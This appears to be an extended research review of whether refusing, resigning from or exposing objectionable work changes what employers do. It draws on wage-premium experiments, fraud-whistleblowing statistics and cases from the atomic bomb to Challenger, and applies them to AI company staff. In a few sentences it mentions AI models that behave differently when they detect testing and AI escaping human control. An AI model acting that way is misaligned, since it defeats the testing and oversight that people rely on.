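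Mentioning the excuse that someone else might do it anyway may be enough to change what people do. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, gave 2,369 people in Germany choices such as a flight or a more expensive train journey from Munich to Paris. The journeys were imaginary, but for one in five participants, one of their choices had real financial consequences. If they had chosen the flight, they received the €25 difference in price, and if they had chosen the train, a donation was made to cut carbon emissions. Some participants read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. This made them more likely to choose the option with higher emissions, especially for travel and clothing.

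Another excuse, that the seat might stay empty if they did not fly, led participants to choose the polluting option even more often. Both excuses also made people think that selfish choices were more common. These are preliminary results about shopping, where the personal stakes are low. Still, an employee whose manager says that somebody else will do the work should check whether that is true before she lets it influence her, because the remark may affect her even if it is false.

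Colleagues at an AI company may not agree that the work is wrong. If the 2017 version of Bartling and Özdemir's paper is right, the excuse should be most tempting when people lack that agreement. Persuading colleagues that a particular project is unacceptable might then make them less willing to do it. But the trading experiment suggests that their agreement would not be enough if each of them still expected the others to carry on.

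### What objectionable work costs an employer

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether Swiss industries seen as immoral pay more, as they should if many people refuse to work in them. They asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral it was to work in each of 20 industries, and compared the ratings with wages in the Swiss Labour Force Survey from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral (a typical amount of variation between industries) paid 14.8 percent more, after adjusting for differences between workers, jobs and industries.

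The researchers had picked those industries themselves and might have unintentionally chosen ones that suited their theory, so they had research assistants who did not know the study's purpose choose 50 industries. The premium fell to 7.4 percent with ratings from a new group of students, and was 9.1 percent with ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. All three estimates are statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide: the 7.4 percent premium could be as low as 2.0 percent or as high as 12.9 percent.

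Even so, the premium may have little to do with morality. The industries that people rated badly include weapons, tobacco and lending. Lenders, for example, may pay well because they are profitable or because the work is demanding. Schneider and colleagues accept that their adjustments cannot rule out such explanations, so they ran laboratory experiments to vary the morality of the work while keeping everything else the same.

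In one of these experiments, 240 participants competed in markets of six for paid work advising a client on which of ten options to choose. In some markets the job was to recommend an option that paid the client and added to a UNICEF donation for malaria treatment. In the others it was to recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and reduced the donation, while assuring the client that it was the best. Each participant named the wage she would work for, and simulated employers hired the cheapest.

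Wages for honest advice settled close to 2.90 Swiss francs, about the same in dollars. Dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the 15 rounds. Employers also bought about 1.2 fewer units of dishonest work per round. In this experiment, the refusals raised the price of dishonest work and reduced the harm.

They also changed who did the work. Before the market opened, participants played a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another person and the charity, and 27.5 percent lied at least once. In the markets for dishonest advice, the participants who had lied offered to work 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for those who had not. More than a fifth of those who had not lied never offered. Nearly everyone offered to work in the markets for honest advice, so a general reluctance to work does not explain the refusals. The participants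 who had lied also earned more in the dishonest markets, because the refusals of others pushed up their pay.

A company with a bad reputation therefore probably has to pay more and ends up with less scrupulous staff. Schneider and colleagues cite reports that Facebook struggled to attract top recruits after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' personal data, and that tobacco companies warn shareholders that the industry's image makes recruitment harder. They treat these reports as anecdotes, and neither gives a figure for how much this cost the companies.

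The Swiss estimates give a rough idea of how large this cost could be. Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 researchers at a hypothetical average of $500,000 a year. A wage premium of 7.4 to 14.8 percent would cost the company $37 million to $74 million for each year its bad reputation lasted. A rich company could pay that and continue the same program, but the expense would give it some reason to care what researchers think of it.

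The real cost could be much smaller for two reasons. First, the estimates compare whole industries, so they are weak evidence about a company whose rivals have equally bad reputations and compete for the same people. Second, a premium appears only when so many people object that an employer must either hire some of them or pay more to someone else. If 50 of 1,000 qualified researchers refuse to work for a company that needs only 500, it can hire from the other 950 at the usual wage. In the advice experiment, nearly three-quarters of the participants belonged to the more scrupulous group, so the employers could not easily do without them.

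### Refusing a job that someone will do anyway

In the advice experiment, refusing could reduce the number of people who got bad advice, so even a participant who cared only about results had a reason to refuse. Schneider and colleagues removed that reason in a second experiment with 354 participants. Every market had four jobs to fill, and computer-simulated workers would take them if the people asked for more than 15 francs, so all four jobs would go ahead whatever any participant did.

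In the objectionable version, the worker chose a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children, which later participants would read. She also moved donations from Everytown, a gun safety group, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun restrictions. Only 11.6 percent of participants considered moving money this way ethical. A worker could limit the damage by giving up 0.20 francs of her pay, which reduced the amount moved from 0.60 francs to 0.40. The simulated workers always moved the larger amount.

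This is close to the choice facing George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's story who can take a weapons job or leave it to a more zealous rival. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the objectionable work at least as much as the scrupulous version, in which workers passed on a true statement and moved donations away from the NRA, but many participants did not. Among those who had not lied for money in the earlier game, 79.4 percent of decisions were to seek the objectionable work, compared with 96.3 percent for the scrupulous version. Among those who had lied, the figures were 96.8 and 97.8 percent. The objectionable work also paid about 0.55 francs more on average, though the gap narrowed to 0.35 francs by the last five rounds.

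The refusals probably made the outcome slightly worse. Across both versions, the more scrupulous participants paid for the better outcome in 40 percent of the jobs they did, compared with 16 percent for the others. When they refused, they left the work to people and simulated workers who were less likely to limit the harm. One participant left the experiment altogether, giving up a substantial payment despite knowing that leaving would not affect either organisation's donation.

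People may have refused partly to protect their reputations. After each round, everyone in the market saw the others' photographs and which jobs they had taken. The participants in the mouse experiment had no such audience, and some of them still refused, so reputation cannot fully explain such refusals. It may explain part of the wage premium, in which case a company whose staff are proud to tell their friends where they work would pay a smaller one.

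Workers in the objectionable version of the job paid to limit its harm about 34 percent of the time, while workers in the scrupulous version paid to increase its benefit only about 17 percent of the time. Schneider and colleagues did not expect this difference. Workers in the objectionable version may have found it easier to afford because their wages were higher, since the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for pay. They may also have been trying to make up for taking the job. An employee who stays at a company she objects to might well do useful things there for either reason. She still has reason to check that what she does is worth more than the relief it gives her, because most workers in the experiment did not pay even 0.20 francs to reduce the harm.

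### How far this applies to AI companies

None of these studies measures protest resignations from AI companies. Participants could refuse small, clearly described tasks, usually giving up a few euros or francs. A researcher who quits may be giving up a career, and she may be unsure whether her work is harmful at all. Higher pay should make refusing harder, while the prospect of a much greater harm should make it easier, so it is difficult to say whether researchers would refuse more or less often than the participants did.

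In both of Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the people most troubled by the work were the most likely to stay away from it. This pattern may carry over to AI companies better than the experiments' numbers do. An AI company with a bad reputation could end up with a less worried staff without anyone resigning, because people who object do not apply. Researchers who believe they can make AI safer from inside would weaken this effect. Participants in the gun experiment had a small opportunity of that kind and some still stayed away, but many AI researchers may value a larger one more.

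The experiments also don't measure much of what an employer loses when an experienced person leaves. The advisers and the gun workers did simple jobs that anybody in the room could do. Nobody had to finish a system that someone else had half built, or work on one without the colleague who understood it. The premium therefore measures what it costs to fill an objectionable post, but not how much research stops while a specialist's post is empty.

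AI could reduce how much refusals cost employers. The simulated workers in the gun experiment would do any job for 15 francs, so refusals could not push the wage above that. If a company's own models can do a researcher's tasks, the company has no reason to pay people more for those tasks than the models cost to run. Staff would keep more influence over work that the models do badly, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, even if the models wrote most of the code. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of a company's research AI does, because the company measures this itself and decides what counts. A researcher who expects the models to take over more of her work has a reason to object while her employer still needs her.

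## Statistical studies of whistleblowing in other industries

Whistleblowing may have an effect where an ordinary resignation has almost none, because hiring a replacement for an AI researcher doesn't undo what she has told a regulator or a newspaper. There are too few AI cases for statistical study, so the large samples come from other industries, and most of them concern American companies accused of fraud.

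### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with lawsuits that investors brought against large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and dropped the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed each one first. Someone other than the company's board or managers exposed 152 of them. Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7 percent.

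Dyck and colleagues credit only whoever first brought a fraud to light. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had already started the scandal. They also credit the press when a reporter may have had a secret tip from an employee, so the 17 percent credited to employees is probably too low.

Employees do well at uncovering fraud because they learn about misconduct through their ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it. At the energy company Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. But the 17 percent is a share of the frauds that came out, so it doesn't measure how likely an employee who sees a fraud is to report it. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, most of those who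 know keep quiet. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that a board stopped early.

### What whistleblowers add to an investigation

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examines whether regulators achieve more when an employee helps them. It covers 658 cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought over false financial reporting, 22.5 percent of which involved a whistleblower. Where a company had to pay, the predicted penalty was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. Where an employee went to prison, the average sentence was 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. A few very large cases distort averages like these, and the researchers advise caution about the size of the differences.

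Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower. The researchers adjusted for the seriousness of the offence, how many people took part and whether the company cooperated, but regulators and whistleblowers may know things about a case that these measures miss. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), their summary of an earlier draft, claimed that whistleblowers had enabled regulators to obtain $16.86 billion more than they otherwise would have. The published paper claims only an association, which is all the study's design can support.

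ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that in 135 of 148 cases the employee complained after the regulator had begun its inquiries. In those cases the whistleblower could still help the regulator, for instance by explaining which documents mattered.

The study also leaves out every warning that regulators ignored. One man told the SEC five times, starting in May 2000, that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and the agency did not listen. The study's estimate of what whistleblowers achieve will therefore be higher than what someone should expect before she knows whether a regulator will act.

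### Whether companies behave better afterwards

An objector usually wants to change what the company does next, not just see it punished for what it has done. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar companies that, as far as he knew, had not. The first group consisted of 317 large listed companies whose employees complained to a federal labour agency between 2003 and 2010 that they had suffered retaliation. After the complaint, these companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than the others, and the difference lasted at least two years. Wilde's explanation, reported in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that a complaint makes managers aware that regulators may look at them more closely.

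Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. If employees tend to complain when a company's accounting is at its worst, it will often improve afterwards whether or not they complain. But some comparison companies may have had whistleblowers Wilde could not see, which would make the measured effect too small. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* points out that the study covers only employees who filed a retaliation claim. The study therefore cannot show what happens when an employee raises a concern and her employer treats her well.

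The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined several successful suits and estimated how Medicare spending would have developed without them. He used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series chosen to match actual spending before the suit. If spending later falls below this mix, the gap is the estimated effect.

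Leder-Luis found that settlements worth $1.9 billion deterred nearly $19 billion of spending, or about $10 for every dollar of settlement. In the suits about fraudulent spine surgery, the resulting changes in treatment also modestly improved patients' health, which is the closest result in these studies to a finding about physical safety. But he chose successful suits that involved costly frauds, so the average whistleblower's suit would probably have a much smaller effect.

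A leak can also deter people even if no regulator has brought a case. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) found that after customer data leaked from a bank in a tax haven, deposits suddenly left tax havens. Banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value, while banks with no known ties to it did not. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects.

The threat of disclosure alone may change how a company behaves. Chicago Booth Review reports that Lee, a researcher, found that the threat of whistleblowing reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent among companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act. The SEC's reward programme, begun in 2011, had an effect of about the same size. These estimates are better evidence of deterrence than the number of tips. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Do whistleblowing laws work?*, the SEC's programme received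 more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people in its first ten years, but neither number measures how much fraud companies decided not to commit.

### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

Most employees who report a problem tell someone in the company before they tell a regulator. Many large companies run a hotline or website for such reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million of these reports, obtained from a firm that runs the systems for more than 1,000 listed American companies. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active if employees made more reports, gave more detail and got more follow-up from managers. Companies with more active systems were sued less often, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, which describes a 2018 draft of the paper.

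Companies with more complaints get into less trouble. The number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how many of them employees are willing to report, so a company with more reports can have fewer problems. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its employees report 10, while another has 50 and its employees report 30. The second company receives more reports, but its managers don't know about only 20 problems, compared with 90 at the first. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a company like the second to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

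This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble for other reasons. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, warns that a reporting system can do harm if the company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper describes as usual. Such a hotline can make a company appear to follow the rules when it doesn't.

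*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the False Claims Act suits of 897 employees who had first complained inside their company. Sixty percent said the company had ignored the problem, 10 percent said it had tried to cover it up, and only 6 percent described an internal investigation. Most had gone to their supervisor or to top management, and hardly any had used a hotline. Dey and colleagues say this could mean either that hotlines are useless or that they work so well that the people who use them don't need to sue. They also cite a test by Soltes, which found that a fifth of 250 companies had obstacles to reporting, such as a wrong telephone number.

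Companies that most need to hear about problems from their employees may be the least likely to. In an earlier draft, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that employees of badly governed companies were less likely to complain internally before going to a regulator. Those companies were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate, so the employees seem to have judged them correctly.

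### What happens to the people who report

In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 27 employees exposed a fraud and 10 of them hid their names. Of the other 17, 14 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many told reporters they wouldn't do it again. Journalists who exposed frauds, by contrast, were more likely to find a better job than colleagues in similar posts at the same publication.

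Dey and colleagues have a much larger sample and find a similar rate. Only about 20 percent of the 897 employees reported no retaliation.

| What employees said their company did after they complained internally | Share of 897 employees |
|---|---|
| Fired them | 37% |
| Harassed them | 16% |
| Threatened them | 10% |
| Drove them to resign | 7% |
| Demoted them | 6% |
| Suspended them | 2.5% |
| Did not retaliate | 20% |

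Everybody in the table went on to sue, and people whose employers punish them have more reason to sue, so the share of all people who suffer for raising a concern could be much lower than four in five. Suppose 1,000 employees complain and their companies punish 100 of them. If half of those 100 sue, and one in 50 of the others does, a researcher who reads the court files will find 50 people who suffered retaliation and 18 who did not. That is a retaliation rate of 74 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The accounts also give only one side of a legal dispute.

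Selection can also work the other way, because employees who expect severe punishment may never speak up. The people in these studies may therefore have had less to fear than those who kept quiet. Nobody can use data from lawsuits alone to calculate the risk a typical employee takes by speaking up. That would require a survey of employees who saw something wrong, including those who said nothing and those whose managers thanked them for reporting it.

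Whistleblowers' longer-term outcomes are less bleak than the 14 out of 17 suggests. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers. On average they were out of work for about a year, and 52 percent then took a job at least as good as the one they had left. Dey and colleagues also matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position, and found that the whistleblowers later lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower. If neighbourhood income is a fair measure of their own, which is a rough assumption, they lost up to $6,500 a year. They were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce or go bankrupt, but public records don't cover depression or anxiety.

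### Whether money helps

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, but only 14 percent in other industries. In healthcare, the government pays many of the bills, so the False Claims Act, which rewards whistleblowers, often applies. Regulation doesn't seem to explain the difference, because employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to report fraud. The rewards also don't seem to have produced many bad claims, since healthcare had a smaller share of weak lawsuits than other industries. The study found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, made a difference through its protections against retaliation. But with only 27 employee cases, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

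Dey and colleagues offer a better test, using three decisions by American appeals courts between 1994 and 2012. The decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the regions those courts covered. Because each court assigns judges to cases at random, this comes close to a natural experiment. Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits than courts elsewhere. The Department of Justice also investigated the suits for 36.5 percent longer and joined more of them, which suggests that the extra suits had some merit. The share of employees who complained internally first did not fall.

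This last result is evidence against companies' common objection that rewards tempt employees to bypass internal channels. Companies that lobbied over the SEC's reward programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018).

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower can expect about $140,000, which would cover the loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. They multiply the share of suits that settle (18.5 percent), the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share (20 percent). The rewards seem to compensate whistleblowers as a group but leave most of them worse off, because more than four in five suits bring no settlement. Those who do get paid wait four years on average.

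Even these rewards may not last. *Major whistleblower decisions of 2026* (2026), a law-firm article, reports that the drug company Eli Lilly has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the Constitution allows private people to bring such suits.

### Dangers that break no law

In nearly all of these studies, someone seems to have broken a law that a regulator could enforce, and there was often money to recover. An AI researcher may want to disclose something different, such as a plan to train a model that she thinks nobody will be able to control. The plan may be legal, her colleagues may disagree about the danger, and no harm will have occurred yet.

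The finding that insiders know first should still hold despite this difference, because it depends on their access to information, not on whether a crime occurred. It may even be stronger for AI, since auditors and short sellers study a company's finances, which won't show what a model did during a test. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) argues that Medicare needs insiders because it relies on doctors and hospitals to report truthfully what they did. A government that relies on AI companies to report their own test results has the same problem. For instance, the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in were visible only inside OpenAI.

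That example concerns an event, and an employee who reveals a hidden event can bring documents that others can check, much like someone who reveals false accounts. An employee who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can show how she reached that figure, but an investigator can't confirm it the way he could confirm that an invoice was forged. Two honest experts with the same documents may disagree about the risk, and the studies provide little evidence about such disclosures.

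The deterrent effect of whistleblowing carries over less well to AI companies. The companies in Wilde's study probably became more careful because their managers feared the SEC. Managers have no such reason to fear disclosure of a lawful risk, unless the company has misled investors about safety or broken a duty under a law such as California's SB 53. The bank leaks are weak evidence that customers could deter AI companies where regulators don't. The customers in those cases were evading tax and moved their money to protect themselves from prosecution, whereas a business that uses a chatbot takes no comparable risk by staying.

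Another difficulty is that most of the whistleblowers in Call and colleagues' study came forward after an investigation had begun, when regulators could still punish the fraud and recover some of the money. If the danger is that AI escapes human control, helping an investigation afterwards may be worthless. The useful comparison is with the 13 of 148 whistleblowers who came forward before an investigation, but they are too few to show much about early warnings.

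An employee can face retaliation even when no law was broken, since a manager can resent a disclosure about a lawful project just as much. She may also have less protection, because many laws protect only people who report a violation, though the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover some dangers as well. There is also no recovered money for her to share. If she earned $500,000 a year and lost the same 8.6 percent as Dey and colleagues' whistleblowers, she would lose $43,000 a year with no reward to offset it. A legislature could pay a fixed sum for important safety disclosures instead, but none of these studies shows how well-paid researchers would respond.

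A reward programme might also favour tips about offences the regulator is already good at detecting, while misconduct that is harder to detect gets less attention. ProMarket describes an analysis of about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025 that raises this concern about the SEC's programme. An AI regulator that paid only for violations it could easily prove might receive many reports of missing paperwork but very few of a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

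Internal reporting depends least on the law, because a company can decide for itself to make staff report any unexpected behaviour by a model and to give someone the power to stop a test. If Stubben and Welch are right, outsiders should not treat a rise in such reports as a sign of failure, and should worry more about a company that says it has received none. They would also want to know how many reports the company investigated, how long it took and what it changed. Fewer lawsuits would be a poor measure of success, because a company could handle reports of theft and harassment well and still ignore a warning about its next model. Executives may also read such a warning carefully and honestly disagree with it, and a hotline cannot resolve that disagreement.

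## Scientists and engineers who refused, left or disclosed

Most of the whistleblowers in the statistical studies exposed fraud. In five well-known cases, scientists and engineers objected to a weapon, a launch or a product that they thought could hurt many people, which is closer to what worries AI researchers. Some of them worked for governments, so "company conduct" here includes the actions of government programs and agencies.

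### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in January 1944 as part of a British team, only because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In October 1944 the team's head, James Chadwick, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on one, and he decided to leave. Rotblat gave this date in a 1989 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. The date surprised the interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, because the Americans found direct evidence only later, so if Rotblat remembered correctly, he knew more than most of his colleagues.

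Rotblat told Chadwick his reasons for leaving, but the laboratory's intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone else. Security agents had compiled a file that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the dates in it were easy to refute, but that he still had to pretend he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. A box containing his research notes disappeared on the train to New York. He later gave up his old field for medical physics.

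Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. He had been measuring radiation from fission, one experiment in a project that employed more than 100,000 people. Because he kept his reasons secret, no colleague could follow his example. He learned that many who shared his original motive had stayed because they were curious about the science, expected the bomb to save American lives, or feared for their careers. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. That is hard to verify, since anyone else who left on principle may have had to give a false reason too.

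Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later, in August 1949.

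Their report came too late. On 1 June the committee advising Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. But von Hippel and Yoshida write in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) that he responded by asking four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, for their view. The four replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group, however, had wanted a demonstration to help prevent an arms race.

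It might not have done so. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that it would have overcome Stalin's paranoia, or that the taboo against nuclear weapons would have become as strong without the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group who had helped to start the American bomb project, then tried to reach President Truman directly. On 17 July, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how the petition passed through two other officials to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and disliked Szilard. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor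 Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Truman would probably have used the bomb even if he had read the petition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan did not accept. The terms mentioned neither the emperor's future nor the bomb, but Truman could have argued that he had met the petition's main condition.

Groves looked for evidence against Szilard and found nothing he could use. Less famous signers of Szilard's petition had less protection, and many could not get security clearances after the war. Officials kept lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers from the lists that officials used them to retaliate.

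The scientists had more success with the law that followed. In October 1945 the administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the four main project sites sent scientists to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November, and Congress eventually passed a law that put civilians in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 (President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The army and Oppenheimer had both supported the May-Johnson bill, so it would have had a good chance without the campaign. The scientists could now speak to undecided legislators, and Groves could no longer hold up their message. But the final law kept strict secrecy instead of the openness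 they wanted.

The Franck Report itself probably did little for this campaign. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the scientists asked the army in January 1946 to declassify the report. Army censors removed several purely political passages, and the rest appeared in May, months after Truman had abandoned the bill.

Rotblat's best-known work also came after the war. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where from 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War privately discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Governments also had their own reasons to limit testing, including public alarm about fallout, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash added. Rotblat's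 early departure from Los Alamos may have had little to do with Pugwash's influence. Scientists who had stayed on the project also joined. He told Sherwin that for a long time he had not wanted to discuss his departure, until John Holdren pressed him to write about it.

### Refusing "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting pledges not to seek or accept SDI research money. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut, one of the organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers in *Say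 No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

The signers argued publicly that the shield would not work and would make nuclear war more likely, but they had no secrets to disclose. Most did not work for the organisation they were refusing, unlike the Google staff who later objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, so many gave up only money they might never have sought. Signing still carried some risk, because Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he did not want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.

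The SDI office had no trouble finding other researchers. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that in early 1986 researchers sent the office 3,000 basic-research proposals it had not asked for, and that it could pay for only 10 percent of them. With ten applicants for every grant, a refusal would usually pass the money to someone else. The office's chief scientist, who had an interest in playing down the protest, claimed that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. Lisbeth Gronlund, an organiser at Cornell, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that even at Cornell, an electrical engineer was using SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals.

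The pledge was also a message to Congress. The scientists could have refused the money silently, as the American Physical Society's discussion guide *Interface with the Public* points out. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* shows how much Congress gave the program.

| Fiscal year | President asked for ($ billion) | Congress appropriated ($ billion) | Share granted |
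|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

SDI's funding grew every year until 1990, though Congress cut the requests more deeply in 1987 and 1988. If Congress had granted 77 percent of the 1987 request, its average for the previous two years, SDI would have received about $0.5 billion more. The pledge may have contributed to the deeper cut in 1987, but Reagan had also asked for 30 percent more than the year before, and Congress was trying to reduce the budget deficit. By 1989 Congress was granting a larger share of the request than it had before the pledge.

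The signers did not change the law. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain that. In a random survey of 549 physicists, most opposed deploying SDI systems, but 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on them. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about the program himself, warned against pressuring colleagues.

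### The Soviet biological weapons program

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a laboratory in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In October 1989, during a work trip to France, he defected to Britain. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was hiding a huge programme to make weapons from diseases such as plague. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Western governments had suspected it of cheating but had badly underestimated the scale of the programme.

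Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts concealed what they could, but the experts left convinced that the program was offensive. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, admits in *Biohazard* (1999) that he helped to deceive the visitors. He later toured American sites, decided that the United States had no such program, and emigrated there in 1992. His account supported Pasechnik's and added a senior manager's view of the whole organisation. Some experts have doubted his later claims about the most exotic weapons.

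In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin banned work on biological weapons, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits covered only civilian sites and stopped within a few years. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), stress that Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Since 2021 the US State Department has reported that Russia maintains an offensive program, which Russia denies.

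The Soviet collapse would have left the program short of money anyway, and Yeltsin wanted good relations with the West. But the 1991 visits would probably not have happened without Pasechnik, because before he defected, Western governments knew too little about Biopreparat to demand them.

### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints could fail and kill a crew. On the evening of 27 January 1986, he and several colleagues opposed launching Challenger the next morning because unusually cold weather was forecast. Thiokol at first advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), but NASA managers objected. A senior Thiokol executive told the vice-president for engineering to think like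 a manager, and the company reversed its advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager did. A booster joint failed during the launch, and the seven astronauts aboard died.

The engineers were right, but they had not made the strongest case from their own data. The presidential commission that investigated the accident noted in its 1986 report that the flights with damaged seals showed no clear link between temperature and damage, but that the link was obvious once the undamaged flights were included. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. The commission also found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about Thiokol's original advice.

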